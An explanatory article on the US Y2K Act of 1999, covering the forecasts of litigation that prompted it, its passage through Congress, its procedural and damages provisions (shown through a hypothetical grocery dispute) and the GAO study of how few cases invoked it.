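# The Y2K Act of 1999 as a precedent for limiting liability for software and AI

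## Why did Congress limit lawsuits over the year-2000 bug?

The Y2K Act is a United States federal law that President Bill Clinton signed on July 20, 1999. For a few years it changed the rules for civil lawsuits over computer failures caused by the date change from 1999 to 2000 ("Y2K" means "year 2000"). Congress passed it before most of those failures could happen, because of forecasts of a flood of lawsuits. In *Distributing liability*, a history of how the Act came about, Mulvin (2020) describes it as a major but temporary attempt to reshape American tort law. The Act is now of interest as a precedent for limiting the liability of software and AI developers.

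### The date problem and the law around it

Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 98 stood for 1998. These programs could not tell 2000 from 1900, so they might make errors when calculating ages, sorting records by date or comparing two dates. Programmers had adopted the format when memory was expensive, but Nunno (1999) noted in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for Congress, that many recent systems used it too. Correcting one date field was simple, but finding them all could mean reading millions of lines of code, some in languages few programmers still knew. Programmers could also have to test each repaired system together with every other system it exchanged data with. Chips inside medical equipment and power grids could have the same flaw. The Gartner Group, a technology research firm, estimated that repairs would cost up to $600 billion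 worldwide.

A business whose system failed could sue the seller for breach of contract or warranty. It could also sue in tort, which covers civil wrongs, such as negligence or fraud, that a person can sue over without relying on a contract. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which punish the defendant, to the compensation for the loss. A frozen cash register mostly causes a shop economic loss, which is financial harm such as lost profits rather than injury to people or damage to property.

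When several companies share the blame, the traditional rule of joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the whole judgment from any one of them. A rich company with a tenth of the fault may then pay the full amount if the others are bankrupt. Most such rules are state law, so to change them nationally Congress has to use preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

### Produce Palace v. TEC America

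Produce Palace International, a grocery in Warren, Michigan, filed the first Y2K lawsuit. Its co-owner, Mark Yarsike, told a Senate hearing on March 11, 1999, that he had spent almost $100,000 on a computerized register system, which crashed on the store's opening day and kept crashing (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K in the Courts*, 1999). It took more than a year and over 200 service calls to find out that credit cards expiring in 2000 were causing the crashes.

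Produce Palace sued the manufacturer, TEC America, in July 1997 for breach of warranty, negligence and misrepresentation, among other things. TEC replied that it had no contract with the store and had given it no warranty. According to Mulvin, TEC also brought a claim against All American Cash Register, the dealer that had installed the system, and countersued the store for bringing a frivolous case. A judge dismissed several of the store's claims before the parties settled.

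Accounts of the settlement differ on the amount, but in all of them TEC paid nearly all of it. Mulvin gives a total of $250,000, with $240,000 from TEC and $10,000 from the dealer. Tech Monitor reported $260,000, with $250,000 from TEC and $10,000 from the dealer. Library Systems Newsletter's *First year 2000 case settled* (1998) also reported that TEC paid $250,000 and took the old system back. FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* mentions up to $50,000 more for the store's legal fees and other costs. TEC's share was probably $250,000, since the two news reports from the time agree on that figure.

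Mulvin thought the case showed that the cost of a Y2K failure might fall on whichever company could most easily pay, since TEC had neither installed the system nor signed a contract with the store. But Yarsike thought that the courts had worked and that only the fear of a jury had made TEC settle.

Gartner counted nearly 80 suits by March 1999, up from three in January 1998, according to FindLaw. Many were class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of a large group, and they usually sought a free upgrade. Courts in New York and California threw out cases against Intuit, the maker of the Quicken finance program, because the software had not yet malfunctioned. Intuit later promised a free patch anyway. RealWorld, a much smaller maker of accounting software, agreed to a settlement that could cost it up to $55 million, several times its annual revenue.

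### The trillion-dollar forecast

Members of Congress repeatedly cited a figure of $1 trillion, which Mulvin traces to a Gartner prediction of what damage claims might cost. Gartner's research director, Lou Marcoccio, said, "Nobody really knows," and Mulvin reports that Marcoccio had seen estimates as high as $3 trillion.

Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem how one could arrive at $1 trillion in litigation costs. He started with Gartner's estimate that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. He then used a forecast by another research firm, the Giga Information Group, of two to three dollars of litigation for every dollar of repair. Multiplying the two gives $600 billion to $1.8 trillion. Hatch compared the $1 trillion with an estimate that all civil litigation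 in the United States cost $300 billion a year.

That comparison is between a worldwide figure and a national one. Mulvin cites a more cautious estimate from the investment bank Morgan Stanley of $78 billion to $89 billion for repairs in the United States. Applying Giga's ratio to that estimate gives roughly $160 billion to $270 billion of litigation, less than one ordinary year's worth. The ratio was little better than a guess, because courts had so far decided very few Y2K cases.

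Lawyers on both sides doubted the trillion-dollar figure at the March 11 hearing. Michael Spencer, who represented plaintiffs in Y2K class actions, told the senators that no intellectually honest observer could support it. Charles Rothfeld, who represented the semiconductor industry and the accounting profession, agreed that it didn't deserve much confidence. He pointed instead to the 500 law firms that had set up Y2K practice groups by August 1998. This is decent evidence that lawyers expected work, but it doesn't show how much. Even the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, a Republican who wanted a bill, thought the trillion-dollar figure was too high.

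### The disclosure law of 1998

Congress had already passed a narrower law, the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which grew out of a July 1998 White House proposal. It dealt almost entirely with companies' fear of being sued over mistaken statements, which made them reluctant to tell each other which products worked and which repairs had succeeded.

According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, the act required anyone suing over a false statement about Y2K readiness to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about the truth. That standard is stricter than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Written statements that a company labeled as readiness disclosures got more protection, because plaintiffs generally could not use them in court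 to prove that their contents were true. The act also let competitors share repair information until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law. It did not cover sales pitches to consumers.

Clinton (1998) stressed in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* that the act would not affect liability for the failures themselves. Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator who had co-written the act, thought it was working, and pointed to large telephone companies that were sharing technical information on websites. Christopher Dodd, a Democrat and Bennett's vice chairman, was less satisfied because hospital administrators in Connecticut had just told him that they still had trouble getting assurances from medical device makers.

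### The arguments of 1999

Business groups wanted protection from suits over actual failures. In the first weeks of 1999, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of about ninety industry representatives in drafting a list of demands that, by Mulvin's account, became the framework of the Act. John McCain, a Republican, sponsored them in the Senate as S. 96. The House bill, H.R. 775, went further and included a cap on lawyers' fees. Hatch and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, sponsored another Senate bill. The Senate proposals all included a waiting period before a plaintiff could sue, liability in proportion to fault and some limit on punitive damages.

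Supporters argued mainly that the deadline was fixed, programmers were scarce, and any dollar a company spent defending itself in court was a dollar it could not spend on repairs. Congress adopted this reasoning in the opening findings of the *Y2K Act* (1999), one of which is that fear of liability was leading people with technical expertise to avoid repair projects altogether. Bennett worried that in long supply chains, a firm that had done everything right might face punitive damages because a supplier's supplier had failed. Rothfeld pointed to asbestos litigation, where more than 60 cents of every dollar had gone to transaction costs. Hatch argued for federal action in particular because at least 117 Y2K liability bills, with conflicting approaches, were pending in state legislatures.

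The White House, most Democrats in Congress, the Association of Trial Lawyers of America and consumer groups such as Ralph Nader's Public Citizen opposed the limits. They argued that the threat of lawsuits made companies do the repairs. Leahy made this argument most fully at a hearing on March 1, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Y2K Bill* (1999). He asked why a company would spend money now if the law let it wait for a failure, receive a written notice and then use a 90-day grace period to borrow someone else's solution.

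John Edwards, a Democrat who had been a plaintiffs' lawyer, had read many of the complaints. He told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that small businesses had often asked the vendor for help first, and the vendor had brushed them off or offered a fix at a predatory price. Spencer described one such client, a business owner on Long Island who had bought accounting software for about $12,000 with a five-year warranty. The manufacturer wanted about $2,500 to make it work past 1999. Three days after Spencer's firm sued, the manufacturer's lawyer called to offer the fix for free.

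Much of the press took the same side. Mulvin found hostile editorials in papers from Seattle to Bangor, Maine. The editor-in-chief of the trade magazine *Computerworld* accused vendors of trying to buy "a free pass from Congress." The *New York Times* wanted Congress to wait until it knew how widespread the problem was and, in the meantime, to help with loans, expertise and perhaps special courts.

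Rothfeld answered the point about waiting by saying that the grace period would only delay a suit and would not protect a company that did nothing until the harm was done. That is a fair answer about the grace period, but it does not address the other provisions, which could reduce what a company eventually paid.

Neither side had measured the effect it described, and the statute's findings cite no study. The opponents at least had cases in which a company provided a free repair after being sued. Those cases are better evidence than a forecast, but they do not show that the same companies would have refused free repairs under a somewhat milder law.

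### From veto threat to signature

On April 27 McCain and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered a revised S. 96. The text in the Congressional Record (1999) capped punitive damages at $250,000 or three times the compensation awarded, whichever was larger, and set a tighter limit for small defendants. The White House threatened a veto and backed an alternative from two Democratic senators, John Kerry and Charles Robb. According to Mulvin, their amendment would have encouraged negotiated settlements and shielded a company from some claims if it could show it had tried in good faith to fix its errors and had warned customers of known risks.

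The House passed H.R. 775 on May 12 by 236 votes to 190, with 28 Democrats in favor and nine Republicans against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 128*.

By then the bill had become a problem for Vice President Al Gore, the expected Democratic candidate for president in 2000. Lawyers and law firms had given Democrats $45.7 million in the 1997–98 election cycle. The technology industry, which Gore had courted for years, wanted the bill, and Republicans said openly that they hoped to split him from one ally or the other. On June 10 Gore's domestic policy adviser, David Beier, and the White House chief of staff, John Podesta, met the venture capitalist John Doerr and a group of Silicon Valley executives.

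The talking points from that day, which Mulvin found in Beier's files, concede that technology companies were the likeliest targets of frivolous suits. They also allege that the bill's backers wanted a precedent that would bind Democrats when limits on lawsuits came up again. This fear had some basis, since the journalist Jake Tapper had reported in April that the Chamber of Commerce saw Y2K as a first step toward wider limits on what plaintiffs could win. Dodd, who favored a Y2K bill, had insisted in March that broad tort reform be left for later.

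Dodd's support required concessions. The new version that he, Feinstein and other Democrats offered with McCain on June 9 limited the cap on punitive damages to individuals of modest means and organizations with fewer than 50 full-time employees, so large companies lost it entirely (Congressional Record, 1999). The Senate passed its version of the *Y2K Act* on June 15. Negotiators from the two houses then met to agree on a common text, while the White House pressed for further concessions.

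Lawmakers reached a deal with the White House on June 29, according to *Y2K liability legislation*, an item in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. Both houses approved it on July 1. The Senate voted 81 to 18 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 106th Congress*, 1999), and the House voted 404 to 24.

Mulvin thinks the administration got only minor changes in return for dropping its veto threat. In *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act*, Clinton (1999) listed several, including the survival of state rules against unconscionable contracts, which protect consumers and small businesses from grossly unfair terms. He called the Act "narrow, time-limited legislation aimed at a unique problem" and said his signature "in no way reflects support" for its provisions "in any other context." Gore's office had written down the same worry about precedent in June. However, a signing statement does not bind a later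 Congress.

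## What did the Act change in a lawsuit?

The Act changed how plaintiffs had to proceed, what they had to prove and how much they could collect in suits that other law already allowed. It created no new right to sue. The Act defined a Y2K action as a civil suit, in federal or state court, in which the harm, a claim or a defense arises from or relates to an actual or potential Y2K failure. A Y2K failure is the failure of a device or program to handle year-2000 date data correctly, such as misreading a date in 1999, 2000 or 2001 or missing the leap day on February 29, 2000.

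The conference committee, which settled the final text, extended the definition to "potential" failures. Its members explained in the Congressional Record (1999) that plaintiffs had already filed many cases before anything failed, and they wanted the Act to cover those too. In the final Senate debate (U.S. Congress), Leahy complained that almost any technology lawsuit over the next four years might qualify.

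A hypothetical dispute shows how the provisions work together. A grocery retailer runs its registers and freezers from one computer system. On January 1, 2000, the system misreads the date, switches off the freezers and locks the registers. The retailer loses $1.2 million of frozen food, plus $400,000 in profits because it cannot ring up sales. It blames three suppliers: a small firm that wrote the software, an installer that sold it the system, and a large manufacturer that made the freezer controllers. Only the installer has a contract with the retailer, and that contract excludes liability for lost profits.

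### The letter before the suit

Before suing for damages, the retailer must send each supplier a certified letter under section 7. The letter must describe the defect, the harm, the remedy the retailer wants and the grounds for it, and must name someone with authority to negotiate. Each supplier has 30 days from receipt to reply in writing. The reply must describe what the supplier has done or will do about the problem, and state whether it is willing to try mediation or another alternative to a trial. The retailer cannot use the reply in court to prove liability.

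If a supplier does not reply, or replies without describing any action, the retailer can sue it immediately. A supplier that offers a repair or mediation gets another 60 days to complete it, unless the two sides agree on a different length. It gets this extension only once.

Suppose the retailer mails its letters on January 10. Section 7 presumes that they arrive seven days later, so the replies are due by February 16. The software firm ignores its letter, so the retailer can sue it once that date passes. The installer offers mediation and the manufacturer offers new controllers, so the retailer cannot sue either of them until after April 16.

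Limitation periods, the deadlines for filing a suit, stop running during the wait. However, the wording of section 7 ties this pause to cases in which the supplier has offered a repair or mediation, so a plaintiff close to its deadline could not safely rely on the pause if the supplier stayed silent.

A retailer that sues without first sending the letter does not lose its case. The supplier can treat the complaint as the letter, and the court must then pause the case for the waiting period, including discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. A plaintiff who wants only an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, does not need to send a letter. If the parties' contract or an older statute already sets a waiting period, that period applies instead.

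### What the retailer has to plead and prove

American courts normally accept a fairly general complaint and leave the details for later, but Section 8 requires more at the start. The retailer must file a statement of each type of damage, its amount and the facts behind the calculation. If it alleges a material defect, it must also describe how the defect appeared and why it was material, meaning that it substantially prevented the product from working as designed. Dead freezers would easily meet this test, but a program whose only fault is printing the wrong century on one report probably would not.

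The hardest requirement applies to claims that depend on the defendant's state of mind, such as fraud. If the retailer alleges that the installer knew the system would fail, it must file a statement of facts that create a "strong inference" of that knowledge. FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily* points out that only the defendant may have those facts. The retailer might need the installer's internal emails to meet this requirement, but it normally could not demand them until later.

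Under section 9, plaintiffs cannot recover for damage they could reasonably have prevented by using information they had or should have had, including warnings from the defendant. The usual duty to mitigate, or limit one's own losses, begins once something has gone wrong. The conference committee wrote in the Congressional Record that section 9 extends this duty to the time before the breach or other wrong.

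Suppose the manufacturer posted a notice in September 1999 telling customers to run its controllers manually over New Year. If the court finds that the retailer should have seen the notice and could have saved $200,000 of food by following it, the retailer's claim for food falls by that amount, to $1 million. This reduction doesn't apply to plaintiffs who justifiably relied on a statement about Y2K readiness that the defendant knew was false.

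Two rules in section 13 protect companies that are only loosely connected to a dispute. One covers "bystanders," defendants that did not make, sell or supply the thing that failed and had no contract or similarly close relationship with the plaintiff. If the claim depends on what a bystander knew about the failure, the plaintiff must prove that the bystander actually knew the failure would happen or recklessly disregarded a known and substantial risk. This rule does not apply to negligence claims.

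The other rule is that a plaintiff cannot win just by showing that the failure happened in something the defendant had sold, leased or controlled. FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits*, written by a lawyer at Saul Ewing, suggests that these rules were partly meant for landlords and tenants. It adds that they might also help some firms that repaired other companies' systems.

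A few provisions changed lawsuits less. Section 10 keeps the law of January 1, 1999, on when a supplier can escape a contract because performance has become impossible or commercially impracticable. Section 14 lets federal judges refer a Y2K action to a special master or magistrate judge for findings. Section 17 lets parties in every state court use expert opinion on the final question in the case, as they already could in federal court.

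### Lost profits and the contract

The retailer's $400,000 in lost profits is economic loss, which Section 12 of the Act bars plaintiffs from recovering in most tort claims. A plaintiff can still recover economic loss if its own contract provides for recovery, or if the loss results directly from damage to tangible property other than the system that failed or the goods covered by the parties' contract.

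The frozen food falls under the property exception, so the retailer can sue all three suppliers in tort for the food's value if state law allows. The exception does not cover the profits the retailer lost because of the locked registers. The lawyer at Saul Ewing gives other examples of physical damage that would make compensation possible, such as a fire that spreads because a sprinkler control failed.

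Many states already had a rule against recovering purely economic loss in tort, and the conference committee said section 12 codified that rule. In a letter that Leahy put into the Senate record, the Justice Department called an earlier version new and much broader than the existing rule, because it covered even fraud. The final section does not apply to intentional torts that arise "independent of a contract." But the committee made clear that it would still bar a fraud claim that was really a contract dispute, so the Justice Department's criticism still partly applied.

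That leaves the contract with the installer. Section 4(d) requires courts to enforce written terms strictly, including limits on liability and warranty disclaimers. The retailer agreed to exclude lost profits, so it will probably recover none of the $400,000. If the contract had not mentioned lost profits, section 11 would have left the question to existing state or federal law.

Strict enforcement has two exceptions. The first covers terms that directly contravene a state statute that was in force on January 1, 1999 and specifically addresses such terms. The second, which Clinton's negotiators won, preserves state courts' existing doctrines against unconscionable contracts, including unfair take-it-or-leave-it forms. A small shop that had signed a standard form might escape its terms under the second exception, but a grocery chain with its own lawyers would have more difficulty.

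### Punitive damages

Section 5 requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from any defendant to prove its case for them by clear and convincing evidence. Congress did not otherwise change the state's test for awarding them. Section 5 also has a separate rule for small defendants.

The cap applies only to individuals with a net worth of up to $500,000 and to organizations with fewer than 50 full-time employees. It limits the punitive damages they owe to $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever is less. The table below uses a hypothetical jury award of $400,000 in punitive damages in a state that has no cap of its own.

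| Defendant | Compensation awarded | Punitive damages payable |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with 30 employees | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Firm with 30 employees | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Firm with 5,000 employees | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Individual worth $300,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Individual worth $2 million | $50,000 | $400,000 |

Even a small defendant loses the cap if the plaintiff proves, again by clear and convincing evidence, that it specifically intended to cause injury.

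In the final Act, a large software company had no federal cap on either punitive damages or compensation, but some summaries make it seem as if the Act's cap covered everyone. FindLaw's *New Federal Law Limiting Y2K Liability*, for example, gives the dollar limits without mentioning who qualified for them. It was written before Clinton signed the bill, but after the June changes that took large companies out of the cap. FindLaw's *White House Signs Y2K Act Limiting Liability* describes the cap correctly.

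Courts could not award punitive damages against government bodies. A November 1999 amendment gave colleges and universities the same protection, except for certain failures in their student financial aid systems.

### Who pays when one supplier is bankrupt

Suppose the retailer wins its tort claim for $1 million worth of food. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the software firm, 30 percent to the installer and 10 percent to the manufacturer. The software firm is insolvent and can pay nothing.

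Under joint and several liability, the retailer could collect the entire $1 million from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then ask the installer for a contribution, but the two would have to cover the software firm's share.

Section 6 replaces this with proportionate liability in Y2K actions other than contract actions. The installer owes $300,000 and the manufacturer owes $100,000, which leaves the insolvent firm's $600,000 share unpaid. The conference committee thought it "inherently unfair" to make a defendant with limited blame pay for everything. But purely proportionate liability would put the whole unpaid share on the retailer, which in this example did nothing to cause the failure.

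Congress therefore added a partial remedy. On a motion made within six months of the final judgment, the court can find that a defendant's share is uncollectible. Each of the other defendants is then liable for that share "in proportion to the percentage of responsibility of that defendant." This could mean either that the installer pays 30 percent of the missing $600,000 and the manufacturer 10 percent, or that the two divide the whole $600,000 in the ratio of their fault, three to one.

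| | Joint and several liability | The Act, if each pays its own percentage of the missing share | The Act, if the two divide the whole missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer pays | Up to $1 million | $480,000 | $750,000 |
| Manufacturer pays | Up to $1 million | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| Retailer collects | $1 million | $640,000 | $1 million |

Lawyers have read the wording both ways. FindLaw's 1999 memorandum *The New Y2K Act* describes the other defendants as liable for up to the full missing share. Congress had used almost the same words in a 1995 law on securities lawsuits, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA). Lobdell and Napolitan (2012), in *Apportionment of Liability Under the PSLRA*, take those words to mean that each defendant pays only its own percentage of the missing share.

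The lower figure is probably right, because of another clause in section 6. A defendant that recklessly disregarded the risk of injury has to pay 50 percent more toward the missing share, which for the installer would be another $90,000. The Act also bars the plaintiff from collecting more than the missing share in total. If the solvent defendants already had to cover all of it, the extra payment for recklessness could never increase what the plaintiff receives.

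The conference committee's explanation does not settle the matter. The committee wrote that each defendant would pay "an additional 100 percent of its proportionate share" toward the missing amount, up from a limit of 50 percent in the Senate's version. Wyden told the Senate that the change had doubled what solvent defendants would owe. FindLaw's *Commercial Developments* describes the similar limit in the 1995 law as half of the defendant's own share of the damages. Doubling such a limit would let the retailer collect up to $400,000 more from the two solvent suppliers, or $800,000 altogether. But the enacted text contains no such limit.

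Some defendants and plaintiffs fall outside the ordinary rule:

- A defendant that specifically intended to injure the plaintiff, or knowingly committed fraud, remains jointly and severally liable for the whole judgment. Recklessness is not enough. The definition of fraud joins a false statement and a misleading omission with "and," so on a literal reading the plaintiff has to prove both.
- An individual plaintiff worth less than $200,000, whose damages exceed 10 percent of that net worth, can collect the entire missing share from any solvent defendant. Someone worth $150,000 would qualify with damages of $20,000.
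- A consumer who sues alone over a defective consumer product can do the same, whatever the consumer's net worth. Members of a class action cannot.

The retailer is a company, so neither of the exceptions for plaintiffs helps it.

Two other details could reduce what the retailer collects. The jury divides fault among everyone who contributed to the loss, including the retailer and perhaps companies that nobody has sued. The rule on missing shares covers only defendants, so the retailer would bear any share assigned to an absent company. Courts might have resisted dividing fault so widely. Lobdell and Napolitan report that the trial court in the Enron securities case divided it only among parties that had themselves broken the securities laws, although the two lawyers think the court misread the statute.

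If one supplier settles early, the judgment falls by the amount it paid or by its share of the fault, whichever is greater. Suppose the manufacturer settles for $50,000 and the jury later finds $1 million in damages and assigns the manufacturer 10 percent of the fault. The judgment falls by $100,000, so the retailer loses $50,000 by having settled for too little.

### Class actions

Suppose hundreds of other grocers used the same software and one of them files a class action. Under section 15, a claim that a product was defective can proceed as a class action only if the court finds that the defect would be material to most class members. Each member must receive a notice that includes the lawyers' fee arrangements.

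Section 15 also gives federal courts jurisdiction over Y2K class actions, even those based entirely on state law. The exceptions are for:

- classes with fewer than 100 members
- claims for less than $10 million in total, if the class does not seek punitive damages
- cases in which most of the class and the main defendants are citizens of one state, whose law mainly governs the claims
- suits against states and other government bodies that a federal court might have no power to order to pay

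Wyden presented the thresholds as a concession to plaintiffs, since earlier versions had set them at $1 million and 50 members. Ernest Hollings, a Democratic senator from South Carolina, objected that a request for punitive damages now canceled the exception for claims under $10 million. A class of 150 grocers seeking $500,000 could end up in federal court if it also asked for punitive damages. Leahy added that a lawyer who did not ask for them at the outset might be committing malpractice. Hollings and Leahy were right about the text, although a class could still stay in state court by giving up punitive damages.

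The choice of court mattered because federal judges might reject a class that a state judge would have accepted. The Justice Department had warned that valid state claims could fail for this reason. The final Act softens the effect a little. If a case is in federal court only because of section 15 and does not meet the federal rules for class actions, the judge must either send it back to state court without the class claims or dismiss it without barring a new suit. The plaintiffs can then file an amended class action, but the defendant can move that to federal court too.

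### What the Act left alone

The Act does not apply to claims for personal injury or wrongful death. If the freezer failure had injured one of the retailer's employees, the employee could have sued the suppliers under ordinary law, with no waiting period and no federal limits on damages. The definition of personal injury requires physical injury, so a claim for emotional distress alone would have come under the Act. A company that had to pay an injured person could recover that money from whoever was responsible for the Y2K failure, despite the bar on recovering economic loss.

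Most claims under federal securities laws are also outside the Act. Only the bystander rule applies to them, and Clinton noted that it does not affect securities claims in which the defendant's knowledge is irrelevant.

Government enforcement is generally exempt as well, but a government body that sues over its own purchases is treated like any other plaintiff. Congress also gave companies limited relief from regulators. Until June 30, 2000, a company could avoid a penalty if a Y2K failure had temporarily stopped it from meeting a federal monitoring or reporting requirement. The company had to show that it had made a good-faith effort to prevent the failure and had notified the regulator within 72 hours. A factory could use this defense if its emissions monitor failed, but not if its emissions exceeded the limits. Until the end of 2000, agencies also had to waive fines for some first-time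 violations by firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees.

One provision barred lenders from foreclosing on a home because a Y2K failure had disrupted a mortgage payment, but the protection lasted only about four weeks. Hollings had wanted it to cover car loans and credit cards too.

The Act's preemption of state law mostly favored defendants. The Act displaced inconsistent state rules, but sections 6 and 16 preserved state laws that gave defendants more protection. For example, a state could keep a $100,000 cap on punitive damages, but a state with no cap had to apply the federal one to small defendants. The conference committee changed "greater limits" to "stricter limits" in section 16 so that nobody could argue that a higher state cap survived.

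The Act displaced only inconsistent state rules and left in place state statutes that specifically forbade certain contract terms. Leahy overstated its reach when he told the Senate that the bill would preempt the consumer protection laws of all 50 states. But he was right that an ordinary consumer had to go through the same notice and pleading steps as a large company.

The Act applied to suits brought after January 1, 1999, more than six months before Clinton signed it. It covered only failures that happened before January 1, 2003, even if the plaintiff sued later, so a suit filed in 2004 over a failure in December 2002 would still have come under it. Congress never set a date for removing the text, and the provisions are still in the U.S. Code.

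## Did the Act have any effect?

The Act changed the course of a small number of lawsuits, mostly by moving them to another court or delaying them. There is little evidence that it prevented many others. The best source on its use is *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Leahy and Hollings requested the study.

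### The count of cases

GAO did its work between April and August 2000. It asked the federal courts and the court systems of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico for help, but only Hawaii and New Jersey could search their records for Y2K cases. Another 41 did not record whether a case raised Y2K issues, and nine did not reply. The federal courts sorted more than 200,000 civil filings a year into broad categories such as contract or product liability. GAO therefore relied mainly on a legal search service and on lists from a law firm, a legal publisher and an association of insurance and corporate lawyers.

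The General Accounting Office (GAO) found 95 cases that raised year-2000 issues. Plaintiffs had filed 53 of them too early for the Act to apply. GAO requested court papers from the other 42 and found that the Act had been invoked in 18, 12 in federal court and six in state court.

| Year filed | Cases raising year-2000 issues | Cases that invoked the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2 | Not eligible |
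| 1998 | 51 | Not eligible |
| 1999 | 41 | 18 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0 |

The only case from 2000 was a suit that Owens Corning filed against an insurance company on March 17.

GAO warned that there might be more than 18 such cases. It also had no data on how often anyone sent the pre-suit letter the Act required, or how often a letter led to a settlement. If the Act worked mainly by leading parties to settle before anyone sued, court records would not show it.

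Defendants invoked the Act first in 15 of the 18 cases. Ten cases involved a dispute over whether a federal or a state court should hear the suit, and the defendant asked for the federal court in nine of those. Ten cases involved the rules on class actions, and six involved mediation or another alternative to a trial. Most cases raised more than one of these issues. GAO describes no dispute over proportionate liability or the cap on punitive damages.

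Plaintiffs filed 17 of the 18 cases by the end of July 1999, the month Clinton signed the Act, and the last in August. So the Act mostly affected suits already under way, and none began after the date change. In most of them, a customer wanted the manufacturer to pay for repairing or replacing a product before it failed.

### What happened in the cases

Medimatch, a business customer of Lucent Technologies, began leasing a Merlin Legend telephone system in 1993. It paid $69,836 under the lease and arranged in 1997 to buy the system for another $32,550. In 1998 Lucent and its co-defendants told customers that the system was not ready for 2000 and that they had no fix to offer. Medimatch brought a class action in June 1999, alleging consumer fraud and breach of warranty, among other things. Eight days after Clinton signed the Act, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case because the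 complaint did not meet the Act's pleading requirements, although Medimatch had filed it before the Act existed. They also asked the court to treat the complaint as the pre-suit letter the Act required. Judge Henderson let part of the case go ahead in *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part, Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*.

Xerox wanted its property insurer, American Guarantee, to cover its Y2K repairs, which Xerox had estimated at $183 million. The insurer sued in New York in July 1999 for a ruling that the policy did not cover the repairs, and Xerox sued the insurer in Connecticut a day later. Xerox then announced that it would treat the New York complaint as a pre-suit letter under the Act, which would have paused the New York case while Xerox's Connecticut case went forward. In November the New York judge refused to pause the case, holding that on "a plain reading" the Act did not cover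 insurance litigation. The judge added that even if it did, Xerox had given up the right to a pause by suing in Connecticut.

In another case, several hospitals sued Keane, a software company, over a records system that had cost each customer about $300,000 or more. Keane had canceled its support agreements, and the hospitals said it would extend them only for customers who waived their Y2K claims. A federal judge in Iowa refused to let the hospitals sue as a class because they had identified at most 81 members. According to GAO, the judge read the Act as requiring 100. An appeals court agreed. That minimum applies only in federal court, so the hospitals might still have been able to bring a class action in state court. Their individual claims remained, and the district court set a trial for February 2001.

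A second case against Lucent shows how long the choice of court could delay a suit. The law firm Beatie, King & Abate filed it in a New York state court in January 1999, and Lucent used the Act to move it to federal court that August. Other customers later joined as plaintiffs and sought to represent everyone in the country who had acquired any of sixty products over ten years. Judge Koeltl (2002), in *Lewis Tree Service, Inc. v. Lucent Technologies Inc*, rejected the class. In December 2002, after the case had spent more than three years in federal court, he sent the one remaining plaintiff back to state court over Lucent's objection. He held that the Act gave federal courts power over Y2K class actions but not over other Y2K suits.

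According to IT World Canada, Leahy said the GAO study confirmed that the Act was "mostly used by big companies to delay or sidetrack relief to consumers." The Lucent cases support his claim about delay. But several plaintiffs were businesses, and it is not clear that they would have won any relief without the Act.

Some cases also went roughly as the Act's supporters had hoped. Vernis & Bowling, a Florida law firm, sued the telephone manufacturer Nortel over systems that it said could not handle dates after 1999. Nortel replied that the defect was not material under the Act because it affected only how the year appeared on five minor reports. The judge ordered mediation in November 1999, and the two sides settled in December. Of the eight cases that had ended by the time of the study, five settled and none ended in a judgment for the plaintiff. Mediation did not always work. Liberation Publications,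 a publisher suing over its telephone system, argued that the defendants would use mediation to fix its one system and so get rid of the claims of up to 100,000 other customers. The judge ordered mediation anyway, and three months later the parties reported that they had not agreed.

### Was there a flood to prevent?

Harris Miller, president of the Information Technology Association of America, credited the Act for the small number of suits, telling IT World Canada that because of it companies "didn't get sidetracked into a legal firestorm." There are other good explanations for the small number.

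Apart from the Act, one reason for the lack of Y2K lawsuits may be that not much went wrong. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), an engineer who had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, lists dozens of failures on and after January 1, 2000. Fifteen nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, 800 slot machines stopped at a Delaware racetrack, and a video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a rental that appeared to be 100 years overdue. Many of the failures ended when someone restarted the system or reset the date, so they left little loss to sue over.

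The most serious failure on the list happened in Britain, where software at nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Even if this had happened in the United States, the Act would not have limited a claim for physical injury.

Bennett thought the public had underestimated the trouble Y2K caused. The Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that he told the Senate many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures. American companies may have kept quiet too, but a customer with a large loss would have had a reason to sue.

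Repairs are part of the reason so little failed. When Chrysler tested one assembly plant by setting its clocks forward to December 31, 1999, the security system locked everyone in or out. BP's exploration arm said that a single error it found on its oil platforms justified its whole repair program. Thomas also thinks that suppliers, consultants and headline writers had exaggerated the danger, and that systems depended on each other less than people had feared. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10 percent used dates. Only 4 percent of those, or about three controllers, had a problem with 2000. It is hard to say how much of the calm was due to repairs and how much to the danger being smaller than claimed. The difference hardly matters for the question of lawsuits unless the Act itself caused the repairs.

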